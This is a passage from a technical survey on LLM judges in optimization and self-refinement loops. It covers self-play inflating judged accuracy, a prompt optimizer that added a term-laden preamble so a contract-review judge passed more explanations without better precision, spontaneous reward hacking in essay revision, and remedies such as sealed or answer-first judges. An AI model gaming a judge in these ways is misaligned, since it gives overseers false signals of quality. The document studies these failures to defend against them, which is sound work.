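| 4B model, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 |

In the two high-accuracy settings, the gap between judged and actual accuracy was small because there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept. The judge was still unreliable. With step-by-step reasoning, it accepted 54% of wrong answers after self-play.

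Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer in a short format that left little room for reasoning. The headline result therefore describes a model working well beyond its ability, as it might on harder problems. Programming tasks are a more natural test. A 1.7B model solved about 27% of them in a single attempt. When it chose the best of 16 attempts by its own judgment, the share of working programs rose only to 29%, while the gap between its approval rate and the unit-test pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points.

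Inflation does not happen in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and stayed level in the other two. A Llama model showed a weaker effect because it was a strict judge, accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers to begin with.

### Whether other judges catch the errors

A natural remedy is to use a different judge. Zhou had five models, four of which had played no part in the training, grade the same answers from before and after self-play. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model accepted.

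| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

The last row is an ensemble of three model families that accepts an answer only if all three do. In the run shown, its best of three, it still accepted 55% of wrong answers, hardly fewer than its strictest member alone. It would have accepted 47% if the judges had made independent errors. Its average over the three runs was 65%. The judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, so a unanimous verdict added little evidence.

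Training against the ensemble raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. The rate also rose from 56% to 85% for a Qwen3-14B judge not used in the training. Telling a single judge to recompute the solution left its rate at 72%, while making it commit to its own answer first worked far better.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used reinforcement learning to train two small generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight separate judges on the same mathematics problems, in 12 pairings. Accuracy on new questions rose by no more than 4 points in any pairing, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Under the weakest judges, accuracy fell sharply. With a 1.5B judge, the smaller generator's approval rate rose from 68% to nearly 100% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. In one typical wrong answer, which even a 7B judge accepted, every step was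 correct until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Wang, like Zhou, ran a control with exact match as the reward. It raised the larger generator's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges caused that model's lack of progress when they supplied the reward. The smaller generator made no clear progress even with exact match, so its flat accuracy under the better judges may have had other causes.

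Better judges limited the damage. Late in training of the smaller generator, Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of wrong answers. But size alone is a poor predictor, since Llama and OLMo judges about as large as the largest Qwen judge accepted 76% and 89%. Wang also found less transfer between judges than Zhou did. A 3B Llama judge was barely more likely to accept wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge than other wrong answers, and only somewhat more likely to accept those from training against the larger Qwen judges. The two results agree in one respect, since Llama was also the judge least affected by self-play in Zhou's comparison.

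*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that generators trained against judges that reason before scoring also earned rising scores from a separate, larger judge, while those trained against ordinary judges did not. Wang notes that some of this success came from adversarial outputs. A high score from a second judge is weak evidence of quality if the same tricks work on both judges.

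### A shortcut written into a prompt

Optimization can exploit a judge without changing any weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes production loops in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions. In one, the second model reviewed contract clauses and explained any violations it found, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers.

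This judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the explanations' pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The reviewing model's precision in finding defects did not change. The higher pass rate would probably have held on a larger test set, because the preamble could precede an explanation of any clause.

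The evidence is limited. Wahi gives no figures for precision, and the pass rates come from single runs. The test suites that scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases, and no single total below 20 could produce both percentages, so the two rates apparently cover different sets of cases. Still, the mechanism is easy to see in the prompt itself.

The case also shows that the length of an edit does not measure how far it shifts a model's outputs, since a single added instruction can change every one of them. Limiting the number of edits, as Wahi's loops did, therefore does not provide the protection that a limit on divergence would.

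### How the speed compares with sampling theory

The majority-vote attack produces a false gain of about $\frac1\pi\sqrt{k/n}$ after $k$ one-bit rounds on $n$ items. Self-play raised Zhou's pass rate by 22 points, and the attack would need about 720 rounds to match that on a test of 1,319 yes/no items. Zhou's generator received a similar number of replies, 1,024 verdicts over two iterations, each on a single answer.

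If the test grew to a million items, the attack would need about 545,000 rounds. But Zhou's gain would not shrink, because the verdicts concerned other questions and the gain had already carried over to new ones.

A false gain can also grow faster than the $\sqrt k$ rule predicts. Under that rule, doubling the gain takes four times as many rounds. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and during reinforcement learning $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Together these results suggest that the score rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so doubling the gain takes only twice as many. This estimate is rough because Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted the proxy scores well, and because part of the gain early in training is real.

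In Wang's runs, judges lost 30% of their initial tendency to reject wrong answers after only 13 to 49 training steps, depending on the pairing. Each step used 64 answers, so this took roughly 800 to 3,200 verdicts. The contract-review prompt needed only one successful revision.

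## What happens over successive rounds of self-refinement

In many refinement loops, a model writes an essay, a translation or a program, a judge comments on it, and the model revises it, with no training and no reused test set. Often the judge is the same model with a different prompt. What the model learns about the judge in these loops lasts only while it works on that one piece, whereas the generators in the previous section carried what they learned into later work through changed weights or instructions.

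### The loop introduced by Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave this loop its standard form. One language model plays every part, using three prompts:

1. With the first prompt, the model writes a draft.
2. With the second, it reads the task and the current draft and writes feedback. The prompt asks for comments that point to a specific passage and suggest a concrete change.
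3. With the third, it revises the draft. It now also reads all earlier drafts and feedback, so that it does not repeat mistakes.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback asks for nothing more, or for at most four rounds.

Madaan and colleagues tested self-refinement with three OpenAI models on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 points. That average combines different kinds of measurement. In one task, the model had to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, and the score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds. In the dialogue task, GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% of comparisons and its first drafts won 25.4%, and the reported gain of 49 points is the difference between those two percentages.

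Self-refinement barely improved mathematics scores, with GPT-4 rising from 92.9% to 93.1%. The feedback was the weak point. ChatGPT's feedback on its own answers found no problems in 94% of cases, and gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. In a sample of 35 failed revisions in mathematics and programming, bad feedback caused 94% of the failures, and faulty execution of good feedback caused the other 6%.

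Newer models have also gained little from unaided revision on hard problems. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist of about ten. Over five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3%, and no model gained more than 2.6 points.

Both studies measured whether the work improved, but neither recorded how highly the model rated its own work in each round, so they cannot show whether its ratings diverged from the work's quality.

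### Pan and colleagues' essay experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started from 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both author and judge. The judge scored each version from 1 to 10 on style, depth, detail and conventions (grammar and punctuation), gave an overall score and wrote suggestions. The author then rewrote the essay, for five rounds in total. Each role could see either one or three previous rounds, and the four combinations produced 92 sequences of essays for each model.

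To get independent scores, Pan and colleagues hired 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each version with the same rubric. No rater saw more than one version from the same sequence, so none could reward a version for improving on the last one.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off at a high value, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. The humans and the judge agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but on the other criteria the humans saw no improvement after the first revision, or saw later versions get worse. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but the human scores rose in the later rounds and the two sets of scores moved closer together.

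In one published GPT-3.5 sequence, the essay describes a student whose choral speaking team didn't turn up for practice. After the first revision, the judge asked for deeper reflection on what the experience meant. The author changed some wording in the opening paragraph and added two general sentences about trust and inspiration at the end, and the judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returned the text unchanged, but the judge lowered depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7, so at least some of the variation in its scores was noise.

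In the most informative comparison, Pan and colleagues scored every GPT-3.5 essay using another copy of the same model, which had the same rubric but didn't see the conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones.

### Where the judge lost its independence

For a single piece of work, the error in the judge's score has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{score in the loop}-\text{true quality}}_{\text{total error}}=\underbrace{\text{score in the loop}-\text{score without history}}_{\text{history effect}}+\underbrace{\text{score without history}-\text{true quality}}_{\text{proxy gap}}.$$

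In the GPT-3.5 experiment, nearly all of the error was due to the history effect. The judge's assessments changed because it read each new version together with its own earlier advice and the author's response to it. A copy of GPT-3.5 that read the same essays without this history did not misjudge them, so the essays had not become misleading to GPT-3.5 in general.

This result fits poorly with Pan and colleagues' explanation. They suggest that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, and that the edits move toward text that both overrate. But the copy without the history has those blind spots too, so it should have overrated the same essays. A simpler explanation is that the judge gives higher scores when the author follows its suggestions, whether or not the essay improves.

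That account also has a problem, because a judge that rewards compliance should show a gap even when it has seen more previous rounds than the author. The gap was not statistically significant in that case, or when the author had seen more. It was clear when both had seen the same number of rounds, and wider when both had seen three than when both had seen one. However, each combination had only 23 starting essays, and finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another does not establish that the two settings differ, so the evidence that matching histories matter is weaker than the evidence that history matters at all.

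In a later experiment, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*) had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a revision history. The history described the text as a revision and gave it a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the passing mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included this history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. When the researchers tested GPT-4.1 further on one text, a prior score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9.

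History also made wrong decisions harder to reverse. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to recheck 222 messages that another model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them without history, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the earlier wrong label.

These shifts were downward because all the prior scores were low. A judge anchored to its own early scores would raise them too slowly as an essay improved, whereas the judge in the essay experiment raised them too much. The shifts confirm that a record of earlier rounds can change a judge's score for identical text, but something other than anchoring must have pushed the essay scores up.

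The generator's memory can weaken the check too. In the production loops that Wahi describes, the model that rewrites prompts keeps its conversation history across retries, so it accumulates the judge's objections to its previous drafts. Wahi says this can lead the loop to fit the judge's preferences instead of the task. *COBALT* (2026) reports a related weakness in programming, where recent models often changed their code to satisfy incorrect test cases.

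### Self-bias without a shared history

A gap can also grow when the judge has no record of earlier rounds. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models refine their own translations, sentences and mathematical solutions for up to ten rounds. At each step, the model was given only the latest version or the latest feedback, and it kept a revision only if its own score went up.

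Translation scores ran from 0 for a perfect sentence down to −25, with 1 point deducted for each minor error and 5 for each major one. *Self-bias*, which is the same as the proxy gap, is the model's score for its own work minus the true score. For each model, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations before refinement and after ten rounds.

| Model | Self-bias before | Self-bias after ten rounds | Growth |
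|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 2.3 |

The human scores did not measurably improve for any of the three. Wahi recommends reporting a judge's starting error separately from its growth. The table supports this, since GPT-3.5's bias grew the least even though it was the worst judge throughout. Its bias could not exceed 25 points, so it had little room to grow.

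In one example, the original sentence described mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4's first translation reversed this, and both GPT-4 and the human gave it −11. Two revisions later, the translation still described non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. GPT-4 now scored it as perfect, but the human score was still −11.

Some of the growth may be luck, as in the earlier example of choosing among five equally good drafts. If the first translation and its ten revisions are equally good, the highest of their 11 scores overstates their quality by 1.59 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation of about 4 points, less than the penalty for a single major error, would account for all of GPT-4's growth.

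Another experiment by Xu and colleagues also suggests a lasting preference. They asked GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-3.5 to paraphrase 100 translations from a separate translation system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals, but after paraphrasing, every model's bias in favor of the text increased, mainly because quality fell while the models judged the new versions to be better. The models did not choose among versions, so selecting versions that scored well by luck cannot explain the change.

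Refinement did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure, but no more accurate. When the models had to use many given concepts in one text, coverage rose for several rounds, as it had for Madaan and colleagues. The models' estimates of their coverage rose faster, however, so the gap between estimated and actual coverage grew even as the texts improved.

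### Damage from rewriting

Quality can also fall over successive rounds when the model isn't exploiting the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into HTML, the code behind web pages, and then revise each result seven times. Before each revision, the same model compared the latest version with the picture, gave it a score from 0 to 100 and listed its errors. The model had no access to earlier rounds in either role. Kim also measured the structure and content of every version on a scale from 0 to 1, using an exact comparison with the correct HTML that was hidden from the loop.

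On 476 financial tables, accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 over the eight versions. On 272 tables from more varied documents, the average hardly changed, although about 26% of the tables got worse and 21% got better.

Kim's control experiment removed the judge's comments and told the model only to improve its previous version. On the 99 financial tables with results from both runs, accuracy fell by almost the same amount with and without the comments (a difference of 0.0001). The comments made the model change its output more often, but they did not make the average result worse. If accuracy had fallen because the model was learning to satisfy the judge, it should have fallen less without the comments.

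The timing also suggests that rewriting caused the fall. The first revision accounted for 44% of the total, nearly five times the average for each later revision. A simple model of rewriting, with no judge, predicts this pattern. If each revision repairs 10% of whatever is wrong and damages 4% of whatever is right, a draft that is 50% right gains 3 points and one that is 90% right loses 2.6. Repeated revision moves both toward 71%, in steps that get smaller each time.

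Kim tried five more model families on 100 tables, and the results roughly matched the calculation. A generator with a weak first draft gained about 0.09 from the loop, and one with a strong first draft lost about 0.06. An instruction to change the structure only when the picture clearly showed a need also helped. In runs without comments from the judge, it reduced the number of financial tables that lost more than 0.10 from 17 to 4.

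A good judge could have limited the damage by picking the best of the eight versions. Perfect selection would have raised accuracy on the financial tables by 0.019 over the first draft. But every selection rule that used a judge's scores did worse than keeping the first draft, including rules with judges from other model families. The judge in the loop gave the same score to 49% of pairs of different versions, and its rankings were hard to reproduce when Kim repeated the scoring. On the more varied tables, its choices captured 20 to 28% of the possible gain.

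The average decline did not recur when Kim later reran parts of the experiment, so the severe losses on individual tables are better established than the drop in the average. Some of the apparent damage also reflects a difference in conventions. The model tended to turn a section label into a heading across the full width of the table, a reasonable choice that was marked wrong because it differed from the dataset's answer key.

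*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) describes the same drift in general writing. When a model revised its answers without selection, the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. When the loop kept only the revisions a judge preferred, the fourth version beat the original every time. The second result is independent evidence of quality only if the judge that made the comparisons was different from the one that selected the revisions.

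### Comparing the rounds with the theory

To test whether the gap between the in-loop judge's score and an independent score grows with the number of rounds, a study needs both scores at several points. Many studies report only the in-loop judge's score. *HLER* (2026) describes a system that writes economics papers and revises them in response to an AI reviewer. Over 12 runs, the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 5.9 after one revision and 6.3 at the end. Scores for clarity rose most and scores for novelty hardly at all, which is plausible, but no one outside the loop scored the papers. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) evolved small populations of solutions for three rounds under an LLM judge. On two of their four benchmarks, the reported result is the average score from a judge agent, so readers can't tell whether the solutions improved or only became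 better at getting high scores from a judge.

| Study | Revisions | In-loop judge's score | Independent score | Does the gap grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 5 | Every round | Humans, every round | Yes with GPT-3.5, less with GPT-4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Up to 10 | Every round | Automatic metric, with human scores at the start and end | Yes |
| Kim | 7 | Every round | Exact comparison, every round | Judge too inconsistent to tell |
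| Madaan and colleagues | Up to 4 | Not reported | Task metrics and preferences | Cannot say |
| Lee and colleagues, unaided | 4 | Not reported | Outside LLM grader, every turn | Cannot say |
| *HLER* | Usually 2–3 | Every round | None | Cannot say |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 | Every round | None on two benchmarks | Cannot say on those two |

Both studies that can answer this question found that the gap grew, though they used models from 2023 and 2024. In the essay experiment, GPT-4's gap narrowed in the later rounds, so the gap does not always keep growing.

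It is much harder to say whether the gap follows the $\sqrt k$ rule. The rule describes a generator that overfits $n$ shared test items, with a false gain proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. In self-refinement, each essay has its own loop, so it is in effect a test set with one item. At $n=1$, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error larger than the whole scale, even for work fixed in advance. Averaging over 23 essays does not remove inflation that occurs in every loop.

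Choosing among drafts with random scoring errors is a closer match, and theory predicts that the gap grows more slowly in that case. The highest of $k+1$ scores rises roughly as $\sqrt{\ln k}$ for large $k$. Over five rounds, however, this curve and the $\sqrt k$ curve are almost indistinguishable. If both reach the same gap at round five, they differ by at most 4% of that gap in earlier rounds. By round 50, the $\sqrt k$ curve would have grown to 3.2 times its round-five value and the other to 1.8 times, but none of these experiments ran nearly that long.

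Even a curve that matched the $\sqrt k$ rule would prove little, because almost any process with diminishing returns looks like $\sqrt k$ over a few rounds. Under the rule, the first of seven revisions produces 38% of the total change. Kim found 44%, for a decline that did not depend on the judge's comments. The first of two revisions produces 71% under the rule, close to the 73% in *HLER*, but how much of that gain was real is unknown.

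Xu and colleagues provide a longer series, but over samples instead of rounds. Three open models each wrote up to 32 translations of a sentence and picked the one they scored highest. The table shows the models' self-bias.

| Samples | DeepSeek-MoE | Mixtral | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

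No single pattern describes how the three models' bias changed over successive rounds. DeepSeek's rose steadily, Mixtral's fell before it rose, and LLaMA2's rose quickly and then leveled off. LLaMA2's bias probably stopped rising because its scores reached the top of the scale, since a translation that deserves −21 cannot receive a score above 0.

The evidence on richer feedback is also mixed. More detail helps a generator satisfy the criteria that the feedback describes. When Lee and colleagues told models which checklist items they had failed, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4% in five turns. Language models had written most of the checklists from reference answers, so being told about a failed item could reveal part of the solution.

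Lee and colleagues then revealed only half of each checklist. The models fixed the items they could see but continued to struggle with the others. A judge that scored only the visible half would therefore report far more progress than the whole answer had made. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that detailed feedback, by concentrating improvement on the items it mentions, widens the gap between a judge's score and the quality of the whole answer.

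Detailed feedback can help when it is accurate. Xu and colleagues replaced the models' self-assessment with feedback from an evaluator that had access to a correct translation. The evaluator gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. Translation quality then improved over five rounds, and the bias was lower than with self-feedback. In Kim's loop, removing the comments made no difference to average quality. Across these experiments, the effect of feedback depended less on its length than on whether it was correct and how much of the task it covered.

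## Ways to keep or restore an independent check

A developer can restore some independence by checking the feedback loop's output with a different judge, different test items or both. New items address the generalization gap, but addressing the proxy gap requires a judge that doesn't share the errors the generator has learned to exploit.

### A judge outside the loop

A *sealed judge* is one whose verdicts never reach the generator or the process that selects its work. Huang and colleagues measured what an outside judge adds to the robot loop described earlier and to a similar loop for a driving policy, the model that plans a car's path. In each generation, the loop retrained its policy and decided whether to keep the new version. The researchers compared runs in which the loop's own learned judge made that decision with runs in which an outside judge did. The outside judge used the simulator's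 exact measure of success. It tested the robot from start conditions that the loop had not seen, and the driving policy on recordings from Boston, a city absent from training.

The driving loop's own judge kept three of 30 new versions, and all three were worse in Boston than the versions they replaced. The outside judge kept none of 15. The two judges' decisions differed less in the robot loop, where the loop's own judge kept one worse version and discarded three real gains over 45 generations. Some of that difference came from the outside judge being able to run up to 1,000 paired trials, compared with only 300 for the loop's judge. The final robots were about equally good under either judge. Their success rate on familiar start positions rose by an average of 18 points with the outside judge and 21 points with the loop's own.

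Huang and colleagues trace the disagreements to two causes. One is *judge error*, in which the loop's judge misreads work on its own data. In the generation where the robot's classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures, the gripper was often still holding the object at the edge of the basket when time ran out. A copy of the classifier frozen before the loop began also accepted the examples they checked, so the policy had run into an existing error.

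The other cause, the *transfer gap*, would remain even if the judge were perfect. In control runs that began from a published driving policy, exact scoring on the loop's own evaluation frames would have kept 8 of 15 new versions, all of which did worse in Boston. These versions gained 5.3 points on the loop's frames, lost 4.5 on other drives in the same cities and lost 8.9 in Boston. About 70% of the drop from the loop's frames to Boston therefore appeared on other drives in the same cities. Testing on such drives would have exposed most of the problem, but only data from elsewhere could show the rest.

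An outside judge requires additional evaluation and can miss small gains. Huang and colleagues used a betting test like the one in PACE. Among 76 pairs of driving policies, it accepted 11 of the 12 real gains and none of the 59 losses. In a driving loop designed to produce real gains, the score rose from 63.8 to 67.4 with this test, but only to 64.9 with the loop's own judge. The test left all later gains, each 1.7 points or less, undecided. Exact scoring on the loop's own frames did better, reaching 68.9, because the gains in this loop carried over to Boston.

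Physical tests are much more expensive. Huang and colleagues also tested two versions of a published driving policy on a full-size van, in six blind pairs of drives. The version with extra training got further into a curve in every pair, by 10.4 metres on average, but neither version completed the curve. The results suggest which version was better, but six pairs are far too few to estimate the size of the difference.

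### Why a verdict uses up the seal

Huang and colleagues call their outside judge sealed, but it decides which version the loop builds on next, so under the strict definition it is sealed only until its first decision. This feedback did little harm in the robot loop because the judge drew new start conditions for every generation. In the driving loop, the judge used the same Boston recordings each time, so each decision revealed one bit of information about them.

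The counting argument shows how much that bit can raise the error rate. Before the fifth decision, the four earlier ones could have led to 16 different candidates, so a test with a nominal 5% error rate could be wrong 80% of the time in the worst case. The main driving runs avoided this problem because the outside judge rejected every candidate. An unbroken series of rejections is a single possible history, and for that history the 5% limit still holds at each test.

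A final test set also becomes a weaker check when a developer sees a disappointing result, revises the system and tests it again on the same items. With 1,000 pass/fail items, the first score is within 4.3 percentage points of the system's true pass rate at 95% confidence. If the developer learns only that the system missed a target, the margin for the revised system's score grows to 4.7 points. If the developer sees the first score to the nearest point, the margin grows to 6.4. If the developer reads a written explanation of the failures, the margin is no longer usefully bounded.

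Drawing new items after each verdict restores the statistical guarantee, but the generator keeps what it has learned about the judge. This matters little when the judge is a simulator that checks whether an object is in a basket, but much more when it is an LLM with many quirks to learn.

### A second judge and what agreement means

Replacing the judge with a different model takes less work than building an exact test, and it can narrow the proxy gap if the new model makes different mistakes, though often it doesn't. Huang and colleagues tested five off-the-shelf judges on the 196 robot failures that had misled the loop's classifier, and three accepted more of them than the classifier had. The largest judge accepted only 3%, but it also rejected 31% of true successes across all recorded trials.

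Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent evidence a panel provides. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The *effective number of votes* for $k$ judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39 here, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never be wrong together.

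Many of these questions divide human readers, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators didn't choose. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on a separate test of preferences between answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, and that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models. A more accurate second judge may therefore be less independent than a developer expects.

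A developer can't tell from agreement alone whether two judges are independent. Suppose each is right on 90% of yes/no items. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of items and are both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 90%, they are both wrong on 5%. The second judge then catches fewer of the first one's mistakes, even though the higher agreement looks more reassuring. To find out how often both are wrong, the developer needs correct answers for a sample of items.

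Low agreement is also hard to interpret. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes English test questions for schools. A commercial LLM evaluator scored each question, and its comments became examples and 44,844 correction rules for later questions. In the final run, 97.8% of 9,074 questions passed. Chen and colleagues then gave 390 questions to three judges from other companies, with a separate rubric and no access to the evaluator's verdicts.

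Each judge agreed with the evaluator on 77–79% of the sample, which deliberately included many rejected questions. To allow for lucky agreement, Chen and colleagues used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.33 to 0.43 on the sample, and about 0.13 after Chen and colleagues reweighted the results to match the final run, where rejections were rare. Kappa tends to fall in that situation because two lenient judges agree so often by chance. If one accepts 97.8% of questions and the other accepts 95% at random, they agree on 93%. Actual agreement of 94% would then give a kappa of only 0.14.

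The judges also disagreed with one another, with kappas from 0.10 to 0.40, so the low figure does not prove that the generator had learned to exploit the evaluator. The rejections by question type are more informative. All four judges accepted at least 96% of the multiple-choice questions. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the evaluator accepted 96%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 67% and GPT-5.1 accepted 87%. They rejected questions mostly because the answer key left out valid answers. The 97.8% reliably measures how many questions passed one evaluator, but it is weak evidence of how many are fit for use.

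Because of the anchoring that Kapetanovic and colleagues found, a second judge must also work without seeing the first judge's scores.

### Answering before judging

A judge can become less dependent on the work it assesses by solving the problem itself first. Zhou tested this on wrong answers from the self-play experiment. On a subset of 128 questions, Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it recomputed the solution with the candidate's answer in view. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, even though the candidate's answer was still in view. In a larger test on 1,319 questions, the judge solved each question without seeing the candidate's answer, then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

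The judge's own error rate sets a limit on false acceptances. If it commits to an answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong answer})\le 1-a_J,$$

where $a_J$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the generator got wrong. Zhou put this limit at 7%. The bound also provides a test of independence, since a judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers cannot be reaching its own answers independently.

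The method also worked as a training signal. When Zhou rewarded answers that matched the judge's own solution, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented a false gain, but the generator's accuracy hardly changed.

Having the judge answer first requires one extra solution per question and a judge that can do the task. In Zhou's best-of-16 programming test, answering first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 points to 23. It increased a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 59 points to 64, because most of the small judge's own programs were wrong. Exact matching also can't be used to judge essays, designs and other work with many good versions.

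Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, studied a loop that optimizes against such a judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks in 12 rounds of eight programs, and the two best programs from each round seeded the next. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel counted how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

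| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge answers first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Read durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

The other two tasks were so easy that the generator solved them from the start. On the interval task, the winning program wrongly merged intervals that did not touch. The ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. On the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, so programs with the same fault matched it and scored well.

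In one of the duration runs, the programs ended with the same score on the hidden tests as the judge, 0.667. Gozel presents this as a sign that the search had converged on the judge's mistake. The match is weak evidence because the task had only three hidden tests, so few other scores were possible. The rise in bad programs in both runs is stronger evidence, though two runs on one task can't show how common the problem is.

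Gozel recommends a trial beforehand, in which the judge attempts each task three times and hidden tests check its answers. This cost about 15 pence for Opus. Opus failed all three attempts at the duration task, which correctly predicted trouble. But it solved the interval task only once in three attempts, although having the judge answer first worked perfectly there. The judge wrote one solution at the start of each run and used it throughout, so a lucky first attempt probably contributed to that success. Zhou's bound describes an average over many questions, but a developer optimizing a single program depends on one answer from the judge. If that answer is wrong, the judge rewards the same mistake in every round.

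Few developers appear to use the method. Gozel checked 24 relevant default configurations in eight popular evaluation frameworks and found none that required the judge to answer first. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate's answer in view, which is the version that failed in Zhou's test.

### How many human labels a judge can save

People who grade fresh outputs can reveal both gaps at once, apart from their own errors, but their time is expensive. Developers therefore often combine a few human labels with many from an LLM judge. Let $s$ be the human verdict on an output and $\tilde s$ the judge's, each 0 or 1. The judge grades $N$ outputs, people and the judge both grade another $n$, and the developer calculates

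$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j).$$

The first term is the judge's average, and the second corrects its bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the best weighted version of this method reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. No other unbiased method that uses the same random samples of yes/no verdicts can do better.

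They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with people no more often than the system passes. So even with unlimited judge verdicts, the developer still needs at least half as many human labels as it would without the judge. A good system makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes at least as many can't identify them reliably.

For example, suppose a system passes 90% of the time, and a developer wants to know its pass rate to within 3 points. Without a judge, people would have to grade about 384 answers. A judge that catches all ten bad answers in every hundred but also rejects ten good ones reduces that number to about 213. A judge that misses five of the ten bad answers and rejects five good ones is also right 90% of the time, but it reduces the number only to about 308.

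In tests with models from 2023 and 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that using the judge rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the system it evaluated. Larger reductions are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system, it can reduce the number of human labels by at most a factor of twenty, instead of two.

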